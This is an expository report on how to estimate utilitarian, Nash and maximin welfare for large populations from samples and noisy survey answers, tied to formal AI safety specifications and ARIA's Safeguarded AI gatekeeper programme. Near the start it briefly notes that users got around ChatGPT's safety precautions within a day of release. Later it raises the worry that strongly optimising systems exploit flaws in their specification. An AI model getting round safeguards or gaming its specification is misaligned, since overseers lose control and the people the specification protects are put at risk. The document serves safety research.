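# Estimating utilitarian, Nash and maximin outcomes for large populations from samples and noisy reports

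## What has to be estimated, and why it cannot be measured in full

A welfare rule is a formula that combines the interests of many people into a single ranking of policies. The best-known rule ranks policies by the sum of everybody's wellbeing. Others rank them only by how the worst-off person fares, or treat the choice as a bargain from which every person must gain something. Philosophers and economists have mostly argued about which rule is right, assuming for the sake of argument that whoever applies it knows how each person fares under each policy. A committee of five can come close to knowing this, but in a country of ten million somebody has to estimate the ranking from a sample of people who describe their own interests imperfectly. How much this matters depends heavily on the rule, so nobody may be able to apply a rule with confidence even if it is attractive in theory.

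The problem now has practical importance in AI safety, where some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system stays within limits that society has set. To do that, they need the limits in mathematical form.

### Proofs about AI systems, and what they leave open

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general framework. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification describes, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the system against the specification and issues a certificate, which is at best a formal proof and otherwise an upper bound on the probability that the system breaks the specification. The paper contrasts this with testing, which can find faults but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating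 ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

The certificate holds only relative to the world model and the specification. Suppose a verifier proves that a controller for an electricity grid keeps the chance of a blackout below one in a thousand per year. If the world model is wrong about how demand responds to a cold spell, the proof remains valid, but the grid may still fail. If the specification leaves out the interests of some of the people on the grid, the proof does not correct the omission, and the controller will neglect those interests.

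A specification needs a welfare rule when it has to settle questions on which people want different things. A grid controller's specification, for example, has to settle which districts lose power first in a shortage and how much extra cost a little more reliability is worth. A ban on collisions hardly needs such a rule, since almost nobody wants a collision. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a specification encodes society's risk criteria, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, treats disagreement over how AI systems should behave as fundamentally unsolvable. It recommends work on accepted ways of managing that disagreement, including social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Social Choice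 for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) raises the same issue for the human feedback that developers use to fine-tune language models.

### What ARIA and ASPAI set out to do

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI system within agreed specifications. The paper is the founding thesis of a £59 million programme of the same name, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to build such systems. Dalrymple acknowledged that some of the people affected might have no adequate say in the specifications, and he assigned this problem to one strand of the programme, TA1.4 or "sociotechnical integration". Part of that strand's job was to "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions".

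ARIA's call for proposals for this strand, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months from March 2025. Its open problems included which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences between stakeholders, and ARIA named no preferred answer.

ASPAI, one of the six teams that ARIA went on to fund, appears in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list as "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach" and is led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick. The team wants to contribute to the gatekeeper a framework for combining people's safety specifications, including the levels of risk they would accept. Brill and two other members helped write a related paper. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines which options a society should consent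 to when each person reports a utility for every option and a list of the options they find acceptable. Its simplest answer is to pass an option if a fixed share of people, say 90 per cent, accept it. It also works out ways for minorities to block an option. Neither this work nor ARIA's published plans settle whether to use the utilitarian sum, the Nash product or the maximin rule.

The programme around ASPAI has changed course. ARIA (2025) stopped the machine-learning strand because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and concentrates on verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Aggregation remains an aim. Ammann still wants quantitative bargaining solutions, including for cases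 where information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain, as it normally is for any large population.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now gives most prominence to eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million and has nothing on bargaining. The 18 months set out in the call, counted from the planned start, ended around September 2026. ARIA expected to open a second call, worth £1 million, in late 2026 for studies of the technology's effects on society rather than further work on aggregation.

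### Gains and the three rules

Person $i$'s utility, $u_i(x)$, is a number for how good the outcome of policy $x$ is for them. The disagreement point, $d_i$, is the utility that $i$ gets if the parties reach no agreement. For an AI system, one natural reading of "no agreement" is that nobody deploys it. Dalrymple and Ammann both describe specifications that limit harm relative to a world in which the AI did nothing. That baseline is similar, but they use it to define harm, not to set up a bargain.

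A person's gain is the difference:

$$g_i(x) = u_i(x) - d_i$$

Here, gains run from 0 (no better than disagreement) to 1. This scale excludes any policy that would leave someone worse off than having no agreement. Using it also means assuming that a gain of 0.3 is the same amount for every person, which is contentious, but the utilitarian and maximin rules both need this assumption.

For a population of $N$ people, the utilitarian rule chooses the policy with the highest mean gain:

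$$U(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)$$

Ranking by total utility comes to the same thing, because the disagreement points take the same amount off every policy's total. The Nash rule, which the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950 for two bargainers, chooses the policy with the highest product of gains:

$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)$$

It can do without comparisons between people. Doubling one person's gains under every policy doubles every policy's product and leaves the ranking as it was. The maximin rule chooses the policy whose worst-off party does best:

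$$M(x) = \min_i \, g_i(x)$$

The Nash rule has two other common forms, the geometric mean $G(x) = P(x)^{1/N}$ and the mean logarithm

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln g_i(x)$$

The policy with the highest product $P$ also has the highest geometric mean $G$ and the highest mean logarithm $L$, because $L = \ln G = \frac{1}{N}\ln P$ and neither a root nor a logarithm changes the order of positive numbers.

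The size of an error depends on which form of Nash welfare is used. If a survey puts $L$ too high by 0.001, the geometric mean is too high by 0.1 per cent, which would rarely matter. But the product, for ten million people, is too high by a factor of $e^{10{,}000}$, a number with more than 4,300 digits. The product is an unusable scale for a large population. If everybody gains 0.55, it is a decimal point followed by some 2.6 million zeros before the first non-zero digit. A claim to know Nash welfare "to within 1 per cent" therefore means little until one knows which form it refers to. The two usable scales are $L$ and $G$, and a small absolute error in $L$ is about the same size as the proportional error in $G$.

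The geometric mean is also convenient because it stays between 0 and 1, whereas $L$ falls without limit as any one person's gain approaches zero. This could matter for a formal specification, since Dalrymple and colleagues rule out unbounded evaluations of the world on the grounds that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop optimising.

### Two policies for ten million people

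Suppose two policies are available to a population of ten million. Policy B gives everybody a gain of 0.55. Policy A gives 0.60 to everybody except a share $q$ of the population, who get a smaller gain, $g$. Let $q$ be 1 per cent, or 100,000 people. Perhaps they rely on medical equipment at home, and A cuts power to their districts first in a shortage.

The mean gain under A is $0.99 \times 0.60 + 0.01g$, which is at least 0.594 whatever $g$ may be, so the utilitarian rule picks A. The lowest gain under A is $g$, so the maximin rule picks B as long as $g$ is below 0.55. The Nash rule picks A if

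$$0.99\ln 0.60 + 0.01\ln g > \ln 0.55$$

and that holds when $g$ is above about 0.0001.

| Policy | Mean gain | Mean logarithm | Geometric mean | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5500 | −0.5978 | 0.5500 | 0.55 |
| A, g = 0.01 | 0.5941 | −0.5518 | 0.5759 | 0.01 |
| A, g = 0.001 | 0.5940 | −0.5748 | 0.5628 | 0.001 |
| A, g = 0.0001 | 0.5940 | −0.5978 | 0.5500 | 0.0001 |
| A, g = 0.00001 | 0.5940 | −0.6208 | 0.5375 | 0.00001 |

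Here the Nash rule protects people who get little only in extreme cases, despite its reputation for protecting them. It selects A until the 100,000 get only about a six-thousandth of what everybody else gets.

We can also hold $g$ fixed, at 0.01 say, and ask what share $q$ of people A can treat this badly and still rank higher. The utilitarian rule ranks A higher until $q$ reaches about 8.5 per cent, and the Nash rule until it reaches about 2.1 per cent. The maximin rule ranks A higher only if $q$ is zero, so a single person in ten million is enough to reverse the ranking. A survey that can easily distinguish 1 per cent from 8.5 per cent may be useless for distinguishing one person from none.

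The maximin rule gives one person as much protection as a million, whereas under the main minority-protection concept in ASPAI's work, from Dong and colleagues, a group's power to block an option grows with its size. A group that makes up a share $s$ of the population can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all rank more than a share $1 - s$ of the available options above it. The 100,000 could not block A, because they would have to prefer more than 99 per cent of the options to it, and with two policies on the table they prefer only half.

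### Estimating, ranking and choosing

How accurate a survey must be depends on its use. Its users may want a value for one policy, and they need one if their specification sets a floor, such as a mean gain of at least 0.5.

Often they only want to know which of two policies is better. Then the error has to be small relative to the gap between the two. In the example the mean gains are about 0.594 and 0.55, so errors of up to 0.02 in each cannot reverse the order. Under the Nash rule, with $g$ close to 0.0001, the gap is almost zero and no realistic survey will settle the ranking. The choice then makes little difference by the Nash rule's own measure, though it might matter a lot to the 100,000.

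Choosing among many policies is harder, and it is the most likely task for an AI system that plans. Suppose the system considers a hundred policies, and each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong is over 99 per cent. A system that picks the policy with the highest estimate will also tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a related worry, that the more strongly a system optimises, the more accurate its specification may have to be. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The system needs all its estimates to be accurate at once. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the chosen policy falls short of the best available one by at most $2\varepsilon$.

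### Who counts as a party

A party is whoever counts as one bargainer. ARIA's call and Ammann's thesis both use the term "stakeholders", which can mean individual residents or groups such as patients' associations. The calculation differs depending on which is meant.

If individuals are the parties, the formulas above apply as they stand, with ten million terms in the sum or product. If groups are the parties, each group $k$, with $N_k$ members, enters through its average gain:

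$$\bar g_k(x) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i \in k} g_i(x)$$

The Nash rule then multiplies the group averages, and the maximin rule uses the lowest one. The utilitarian rule gives the same answer as before if each group is weighted by its size.

Suppose the parties are ten regions of a million people each, and the 100,000 are spread evenly among them. Every region then averages at least 0.594 under A, against 0.55 under B, so all three rules, including maximin, pick A. If the 100,000 are instead one party and everybody else is a second, the maximin rule picks B again. The Nash rule, if it gives the two parties equal weight, picks A only when $0.60g$ exceeds $0.55^2$, which requires $g$ to be above about 0.504 instead of 0.0001. Each person's gains under A and B are the same in both cases, so whoever draws up the list of parties is making much of the decision. That choice also determines whether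 the survey has to find rare individuals or only estimate averages.

### Where the errors come from

Interviewing everyone in a large population is impractical. At twenty minutes each, ten million interviews would take more than three million hours, and a planning system would keep proposing new policies after they ended. Even a full count would leave some errors.

Sampling error arises because the survey draws only some people. A random sample of 1,000 contains ten of the 100,000 on average, but may well contain six or fourteen. Elicitation noise is the difference between a person's actual utility and the utility their answers indicate. Someone whose gain under A is 0.0001 might answer as if it were 0.01. If all 100,000 did this, the mean gain would barely change, but the Nash comparison would go from a near tie to a clear win for A. Coverage error arises because the survey cannot reach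 some people or they do not answer. If the 100,000 are all missing from the survey, A appears to give everyone 0.60 and wins under every rule.

To see how the errors add up, let $W$ be the true value of whichever welfare measure is in use. Let $W_c$ be its value for the people whom the survey can reach and who would answer, $W_s$ its value for those actually in the sample, with their true gains, and $\hat W$ the figure that the analyst computes from their answers. Then

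$$\hat W - W = (\hat W - W_s) + (W_s - W_c) + (W_c - W)$$

where the brackets hold elicitation noise, sampling error and coverage error, in that order. Only sampling error is sure to vanish as the sample grows to take in everyone who can be reached. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a comparable limit in reward learning, the attempt to infer what people want from data: most kinds of data leave the answer ambiguous however much there is of it. Suppose, too, that everyone who answers does so sincerely. People who exaggerate in order to sway the result are a real difficulty for any bargaining rule, but a separate one.

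An estimate has accuracy $\varepsilon$ and confidence $1 - \delta$ if

$$\Pr\left(|\hat W - W| \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability covers the random choice of sample and any randomness in the answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, an agency that repeated the whole survey many times would come within 0.02 of the truth at least 95 per cent of the time. Sample complexity is the number of observations needed for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For the mean of numbers between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's bound gives a sufficient number for any distribution of gains. Any result whose proof relies on the estimate is likewise guaranteed only with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the Nash rule, an accuracy claim must also state whether $\varepsilon$ refers to $L$ or to $G$. If including the people the survey misses would shift the value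 by much more than $\varepsilon$, interviewing more of the others will not bring the estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

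## The utilitarian sum: why a small sample is usually enough

The utilitarian rule depends only on each policy's mean gain, and a mean is one of the easiest quantities to estimate from a sample. We assume for now that the survey can reach everyone and that people report their gains exactly, so sampling error is the only error.

### The error of a sample mean

Suppose an agency draws $n$ people at random, independently of one another, and averages their gains under a policy to get an estimate $\hat U$ of the true mean $U$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of gains in the population, which is the average squared distance between a person's gain and the mean. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of the $n$ gains has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly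 the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$\text{SE}(\hat U) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

To halve it, the agency has to interview four times as many people.

If gains lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, which happens when half the population gains 0 and the other half gains 1. The mean gain in a sample of 1,000 therefore has a standard error of at most 0.016 for any policy.

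A formal specification needs a guarantee as well as a typical error. Hoeffding's bound, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, provides one. For gains between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat U - U| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives a sufficient sample size:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

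At 95 per cent confidence, an accuracy of 0.05 takes a sample of 738 people and an accuracy of 0.01 takes 18,445. Raising the confidence adds far fewer people. At an accuracy of 0.05, going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence increases the sample only from 738 to 1,521.

Hoeffding's bound covers every possible distribution of gains, including the worst, so it often gives a larger sample than the agency needs. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, compare it with Bernstein's bound, which uses the variance as well as the range. For gains between 0 and 1, Bernstein's bound gives

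$$n \ge \ln(2/\delta)\,\frac{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Under policy A, where 1 per cent of people get almost nothing, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.0036. An accuracy of 0.01 then requires a sample of 509 people instead of 18,445. The agency won't know $\sigma^2$ in advance, but Bardenet and Maillard also derive a version that uses the sample variance. The advantage disappears if the population splits evenly between gains of 0 and 1.

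### Why population size drops out

The population size, $N$, appears in none of these formulas. Each interview is a draw from the distribution of gains, which depends on the share of people who have each gain, whether the population is ten million or a billion. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats the alignment of language models as a problem of this kind and derives sample sizes for populations that may be infinite.

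Independent draws could pick the same person twice, which a real survey would avoid. If nobody can appear twice, the variance of the sample mean is slightly smaller:

$$\text{Var}(\hat U) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

The second fraction is the finite population correction. It is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the population, and it reaches 0 when the agency interviews everyone. Serfling (1974) sharpened Hoeffding's bound in a similar way, by replacing $n$ in the exponent with $n/(1-\frac{n-1}{N})$. At 95 per cent confidence, the sample sizes become:

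| Population | Accuracy of 0.05 | Accuracy of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 425 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 688 | 6,486 |
| 10 million | 738 | 18,411 |
| 1 billion | 738 | 18,445 |

For a village the correction matters a lot. For a country of ten million it saves 34 interviews out of 18,445.

The utilitarian rule is usually stated as a sum, however. The error in an estimated sum grows with the population, but the gap between the policies grows just as fast, so the chance of ranking them wrongly stays the same. To estimate the total gain, the agency multiplies the mean by $N$, which multiplies both the error and the gap by $N$. An error of 0.01 in the mean becomes an error of 100,000 in the total for ten million people and of ten million for a billion people. In the running example, A's lead over B is about 440,000 in the smaller population and 44 million in the larger. The error in the total matters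 only to someone who needs the total itself, for example to compare it with a fixed cost.

### Asking the same people about both policies

An agency that wants to rank A against B can ask one sample about A and another about B. It can also ask the same people about both and average the differences. With two separate samples of $n$ people, the variance of the estimated difference is $(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/n$. If the same $n$ people answer both questions, it is

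$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's gains under the two policies. Often $\rho$ is high, because people who do well under one policy tend to do well under the other. If it is 0.8 and both standard deviations are 0.2, the variance falls from $0.08/n$ to $0.016/n$. The paired survey then needs a tenth as many people in all for the same accuracy, though each interview takes longer.

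The correlation could be negative if one policy helps the people whom the other hurts. The last term then adds to the variance. Even so, asking everyone in the sample about both policies is at least as accurate as splitting the sample in half and asking each half about one policy.

Pairing removes no variance in the running example, since B gives everybody the same gain. The difference between A and B is 0.05 for most people and about −0.55 for the unlucky 1 per cent. A survey of 100 people favours the wrong policy, B, only if it happens to include at least nine of the unlucky ones. On average it includes one. The chance of nine or more is

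$$\sum_{k=9}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{100-k} \approx 8.4\times 10^{-7}$$

or slightly less than one in a million.

A specification could not cite that figure as a guarantee, though, because calculating it requires knowing that the population contains exactly two kinds of people. If the agency knew only the range of the differences, it could use Hoeffding's bound to show that the chance of a mistake is at most 34 per cent. If it also knew the variance, Bernstein's bound would lower that limit to about one in 2,500.

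About 37 per cent of these samples include none of the 100,000 people, but the survey still gives the right utilitarian answer because those people's gains hardly affect the mean.

The comparison gets harder as the policies get closer. If A left 8 per cent of people with almost nothing, it would still be ahead, but by only 0.002. A sample of 100 would then put B ahead about 41 per cent of the time, and reducing this to 5 per cent would take a sample of around 18,000.

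### When a few people have most of the utility

The results so far depend on gains lying between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that ten of the ten million people would gain 100,000 each under B, while the rest still gain 0.55. This could happen if the agency measured gains by willingness to pay, since some people are vastly richer than others. B's mean gain is now about 0.65, so the utilitarian rule picks B. But a survey of 1,000 people misses all ten of them 99.9 per cent of the time, and then it favours A. The ten people also raise the standard deviation under B to about 100. To get the standard error down to 0.01, the agency would have to interview about nine million people, even with the finite population correction.

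A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up much of the total. In milder cases, a larger sample helps, but slowly. If gains follow a Pareto distribution (a common model of large fortunes) with a tail exponent of 1.5, halving the error takes about eight times as many people, instead of four times as many.

Scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 solves the statistical problem, because nobody can then add more than $1/N$ to the mean. It also rules out what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utility monster", a being that gets so much out of resources that utilitarianism would give it everything. But scaling is a moral choice about how much each person counts. Someone whose ventilator would lose power and someone who would have to reset a clock both get 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best.

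The result depends on how utilities are scaled. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), a study of voting rules, follows its field's convention that each person's utilities over all the options add up to 1. The table below applies this and other methods to the running example, with badly treated people getting 0.01 under A. It shows what share of the population can be badly treated under A before B overtakes it.

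| Scaling of each person's gains | Share at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original scale | 8.5% |
| Divide by the person's largest gain | 7.8% |
| Make the person's two gains add up to 1 | 4.3% |
| Set the worse policy to 0 and the better one to 1 | 50% |

With only two policies, the last method turns the utilitarian rule into a majority vote. Interviewing more people cannot settle which method is right. For a safety specification, losing information about how much each person has at stake seems the more serious drawback, because the people with the most at stake are often the ones the specification is meant to protect.

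### Stratified sampling

An agency that already knows something about the population can use it to reduce the error. In stratified sampling, it divides the population into groups, or strata, draws a separate random sample from each, and weights each stratum's average by its share of the population, $w_k$. If every stratum gets interviews in proportion to its size, the variance of the estimate is

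$$\text{Var}(\hat U) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k^2$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance within stratum $k$. Differences between strata no longer contribute, because chance no longer decides how many people come from each one.

Suppose a register lists the 100,000 people who rely on medical equipment at home. The agency could interview 99 people who are not on the register and one who is. Since everyone within each group has the same gain in this example, the estimate would have no sampling error. Gains vary more within real groups, so the benefit would be smaller. Stratifying by region instead would not reduce the error if the 100,000 were spread evenly across the regions. If an agency knows which stratum varies most, it can also interview more people there and give each of them less weight to compensate. In the heavy-tailed example, an agency with a list of the ten people could interview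 all of them.

Stratified sampling gets difficult when several characteristics matter at once. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) defines it, for citizens' panels, as handling only one characteristic, with an exact quota for each value. An agency could treat every combination of characteristics as its own stratum, but ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 strata. Ebadian and Micha (2024) point out in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* that the number of quotas can grow exponentially in this way until no panel can meet them all.

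### Results on citizens' panels

Most of the recent theory on this comes from research on sortition, which means choosing people by lot to make public decisions. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, for instance, had 100 randomly chosen members. For a panel of that size, Hoeffding's bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.14, at 95 per cent confidence.

Suppose a randomly drawn panel divides a budget among $m$ projects to minimise its own members' average cost. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) prove that a panel of order $\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ is enough for the population's average cost to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, in expectation over the random draw, however large the population is. There are infinitely many ways to divide a budget, so their proof uses a finite grid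 of budgets and shows that a panel of this size is probably accurate at every point on it. Checking the grid is enough because costs cannot change much between its points.

They also show that this is nearly the best possible. They construct a population in which the projects come in pairs with almost equal support, and a panel much smaller than $m/\varepsilon^2$ cannot reveal which project in each pair has slightly more.

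These results rely on strong assumptions. Each person's cost lies between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails, and can change only gradually as the budget changes. The guarantee is also additive. Brustle and colleagues prove that no panel size can guarantee a cost within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible. In a related example of theirs, a panel chooses sites for two facilities, and everyone in the population except one person lives in the same place. The best choice puts a facility in each place and has zero cost. A panel that leaves out that one person may leave them without a facility, and the average cost, however small, then exceeds any fixed multiple of zero.

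Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) do prove a guarantee of this multiplicative kind in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, for a panel that chooses one option from a list. They measure how bad an option is for a person by that person's distance from it. Nobody can then prefer one option to another by more than the distance between the two, so the assumption limits the strength of preferences, as 0–1 scaling also does. Their proof uses a paired comparison, averaging the difference between each panel member's distances to two options. With their constants, keeping the population's expected total distance from the chosen option within 10 per cent of the lowest possible takes a panel of about 10,000 people for two options and 15,000 for a hundred. These are worst-case figures, but they are far larger than any ordinary citizens' assembly.

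Smaller panels can still usually avoid very bad choices. When the task is to place a single facility and each person's loss is their distance from it, another result of Brustle and colleagues implies that 21 people are enough to choose, with 95 per cent confidence, a site whose average distance from the population is at most five times the minimum. An unlucky draw can still do much worse. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a population in which just enough people to fill the panel want one option and everybody else wants another, so a uniform draw could select exactly those people. They also analyse a selection method that avoids such outcomes, but it requires knowing in advance where everybody stands.

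Other goals can be much harder to reach from a sample. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) studies how many voters' ballots must be sampled to find a committee of $k$ candidates that represents every sufficiently large group of like-minded voters. In the worst case, this number grows at least as fast as $k^3$, and for a slightly stricter version of the requirement, no number of sampled ballots is enough.

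The main results of Brustle and colleagues and of Caragiannis and colleagues apply to panels chosen uniformly from the whole population, which organisers can rarely achieve. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that typically only 2 to 5 per cent of the people organisers contact are willing to serve. Organisers then use quotas to correct the imbalance, and Brustle and colleagues leave open how large a panel has to be when quotas are used.

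## The Nash product: how people with almost no gain dominate the estimate

If individuals are the parties, the Nash rule ranks policies by the mean logarithm of gains, $L$. An agency can estimate $L$ by averaging the logarithms of the gains in its sample. But a gain lies between 0 and 1, while its logarithm can be any negative number, so one person with a small enough gain can lower the average by any amount. This is true even if, as before, the survey can reach everyone and people report their gains exactly.

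### The error of a geometric mean

Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $\ln g$ in the population. By the same argument as for the mean gain, the estimate $\hat L$ from $n$ independent draws has a standard error of $\tau/\sqrt n$. The delta method turns this into an error for the geometric mean, $G = e^L$, by treating the curve as a straight line near the true value. The slope of $e^L$ is $e^L$ itself, which is $G$, so

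$$\hat G - G \approx G\,(\hat L - L) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{SE}(\hat G)}{G} \approx \frac{\tau}{\sqrt n}$$

The relative error of the geometric mean is therefore about the standard deviation of $\ln g$ divided by the square root of the sample size. This approximation is accurate when the error is small. For example, if $\hat L$ is too high by 0.05, $\hat G$ is too high by 5.1 per cent.

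Often this causes no trouble. Suppose gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean gain is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.289, so the sample mean has a relative error of $0.577/\sqrt n$. The logarithms of the gains have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the geometric mean is about 0.37 and its relative error is $1/\sqrt n$. The Nash estimate therefore needs three times the sample for the same relative error. For an error of 5 per cent, the agency interviews 134 people to estimate the mean and 400 to estimate the geometric mean.

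In this population, one person in a thousand gains less than 0.001. These people have little effect on the estimate because each time the gain shrinks tenfold, gains that small become ten times rarer, while the logarithm falls by only 2.3.

### How near-zero gains break the estimate

Statisticians measure the pull of a single observation with the influence function, which gives the rate at which a statistic changes when a tiny share of the data moves to some value $z$. Cowell and Flachaire (2014), in *Statistical Methods for Distributional Analysis*, use it to test measures of welfare and inequality. For the mean gain it is $z - U$, which always lies between −1 and 1. For the mean logarithm it is

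$$\ln z - L$$

which has no lower limit as $z$ approaches zero.

In a sample of 1,000 people who all gain 0.60, replacing one person with someone who gains 0.00001 lowers the estimated geometric mean by 1.1 per cent. If the newcomer gains $10^{-10}$, it falls by 2.2 per cent, and if they gain $10^{-100}$, it falls by about a fifth. The ordinary mean falls by 0.1 per cent in all three cases. A person could hardly notice the difference between a gain of $10^{-100}$ and no gain, but under the Nash rule it lowers the estimate far more than a gain of $10^{-10}$ does.

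If one person's gain is zero, the whole product is zero. Suppose that in a population of ten million, a policy gives one person nothing and everyone else a gain of 0.60. The true geometric mean is 0, but a sample of 1,000 misses that person 99.99 per cent of the time and then gives an estimate of 0.60. So no sample can guarantee an accurate estimate for every possible population unless it includes nearly everyone. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion for a Nash rule applied to groups instead of individuals.

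Zeros can also leave the Nash rule itself unable to rank policies. If every available policy leaves at least one person in ten million no better off than under disagreement, every policy scores zero. A specification could first compare the number of people with no gain and use the product for everybody else only to break ties, but that would again let a single person decide the outcome.

The variance of $\ln g$ can be infinite even if nobody's gain is zero and $L$ is finite, and the standard error formula then fails. This is unusual, because the variance is finite whenever the share of people with gains below $t$ shrinks like some power of $t$, as it does when gains are uniform. The variance is infinite if, for example, the share falls by a factor of 2.8 between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$, again between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$, and so on each time the exponent doubles. In that case, halving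 the typical error requires sampling about eight times as many people.

A real population is finite, so its variance is finite if everyone gains something. In practice, the agency's estimate of the variance would jump each time the survey found somebody with a still lower gain. This seems less likely to affect a real survey than a few zeros or near-zeros.

### A and B under the Nash rule

In the running example, B is the right choice if 1 per cent of people gain only 0.00001 under policy A. If $k$ of the $n$ people in a sample belong to the unlucky 1 per cent, the sample puts A ahead whenever

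$$\frac kn < \frac{\ln(0.60/0.55)}{\ln(0.60/0.00001)} \approx 0.0079$$

A sample of 1,000 therefore has to include at least eight of the unlucky people to give the right answer. On average it includes ten, but the chance of seven or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{1000}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{1000-k} \approx 0.22$$

The chance of a wrong answer falls to 5 per cent with a sample of around 6,000 people and to about 2 per cent with 10,000.

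A sample of 100 was large enough for the utilitarian rule, even if it contained none of the unlucky people. Under the Nash rule, the 37 per cent of samples of this size that contain no unlucky people give the wrong answer. Everyone in these samples has the same gain under A, so the estimated standard error is zero despite the mistake.

Now change the gain of the unlucky people from 0.00001 to 0.001, which makes A the right choice.

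| Sample size | Chance of wrongly choosing A (g = 0.00001) | Chance of wrongly choosing B (g = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 2% | below 0.1% |

The larger samples deal with the sampling error, but they help only if the agency knows which column applies to its case. On the standard reading of utility, a person with a gain of 0.001 is indifferent between policy A and a lottery that gives them their best outcome with a chance of one in 1,000 and the disagreement point otherwise. For a person with a gain of 0.00001, that chance is one in 100,000. It is hard to imagine a questionnaire that could distinguish these two people.

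A scale from 0 to 100 certainly could not. Respondents with either gain would have to choose between 0 and 1. If they all choose 1, the agency records a gain of 0.01 and A wins easily. If one of them chooses 0, the estimated product for A is zero and B wins. The outcome then depends on how people round their answers. (Random errors in the answers would also bias the average.)

In either case, choosing wrongly costs only about 2 per cent of the geometric mean.

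### Evidence from measures of income inequality

Economists who study income inequality have faced the same difficulty for decades. One of their indices, the mean log deviation, is the logarithm of the ratio between two averages, as *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, sets out. Those averages are the arithmetic and geometric means, so for gains the index is

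$$\ln\frac UG = \ln U - L$$

Estimating the index requires estimating $L$ as well, so Cowell and Flachaire's formula for its variance includes the variance of log income, which is $\tau^2$ here.

The mean log deviation is one of the generalised entropy indices, which differ in the weight they give to the top and bottom of the distribution. Cowell and Flachaire show that for the mean log deviation, and for every index in the family that gives more weight to the bottom, the influence of a single income grows without bound as that income approaches zero. Cowell and Victoria-Feser (1996), in *Robustness Properties of Inequality Measures*, earlier used influence functions to show that contaminated data can severely distort measured inequality. Contaminated data include observations that do not belong in the sample, such as an income with a misplaced decimal point.

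The simulation evidence is less relevant than it appears. Cowell and Flachaire drew 10,000 samples of 500 incomes from each of several distributions and checked how often a 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true index. For the mean log deviation, the interval did so 94 per cent of the time in the mildest case but 82 per cent in the worst. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the sample, raised the worst figure only to 89 per cent.

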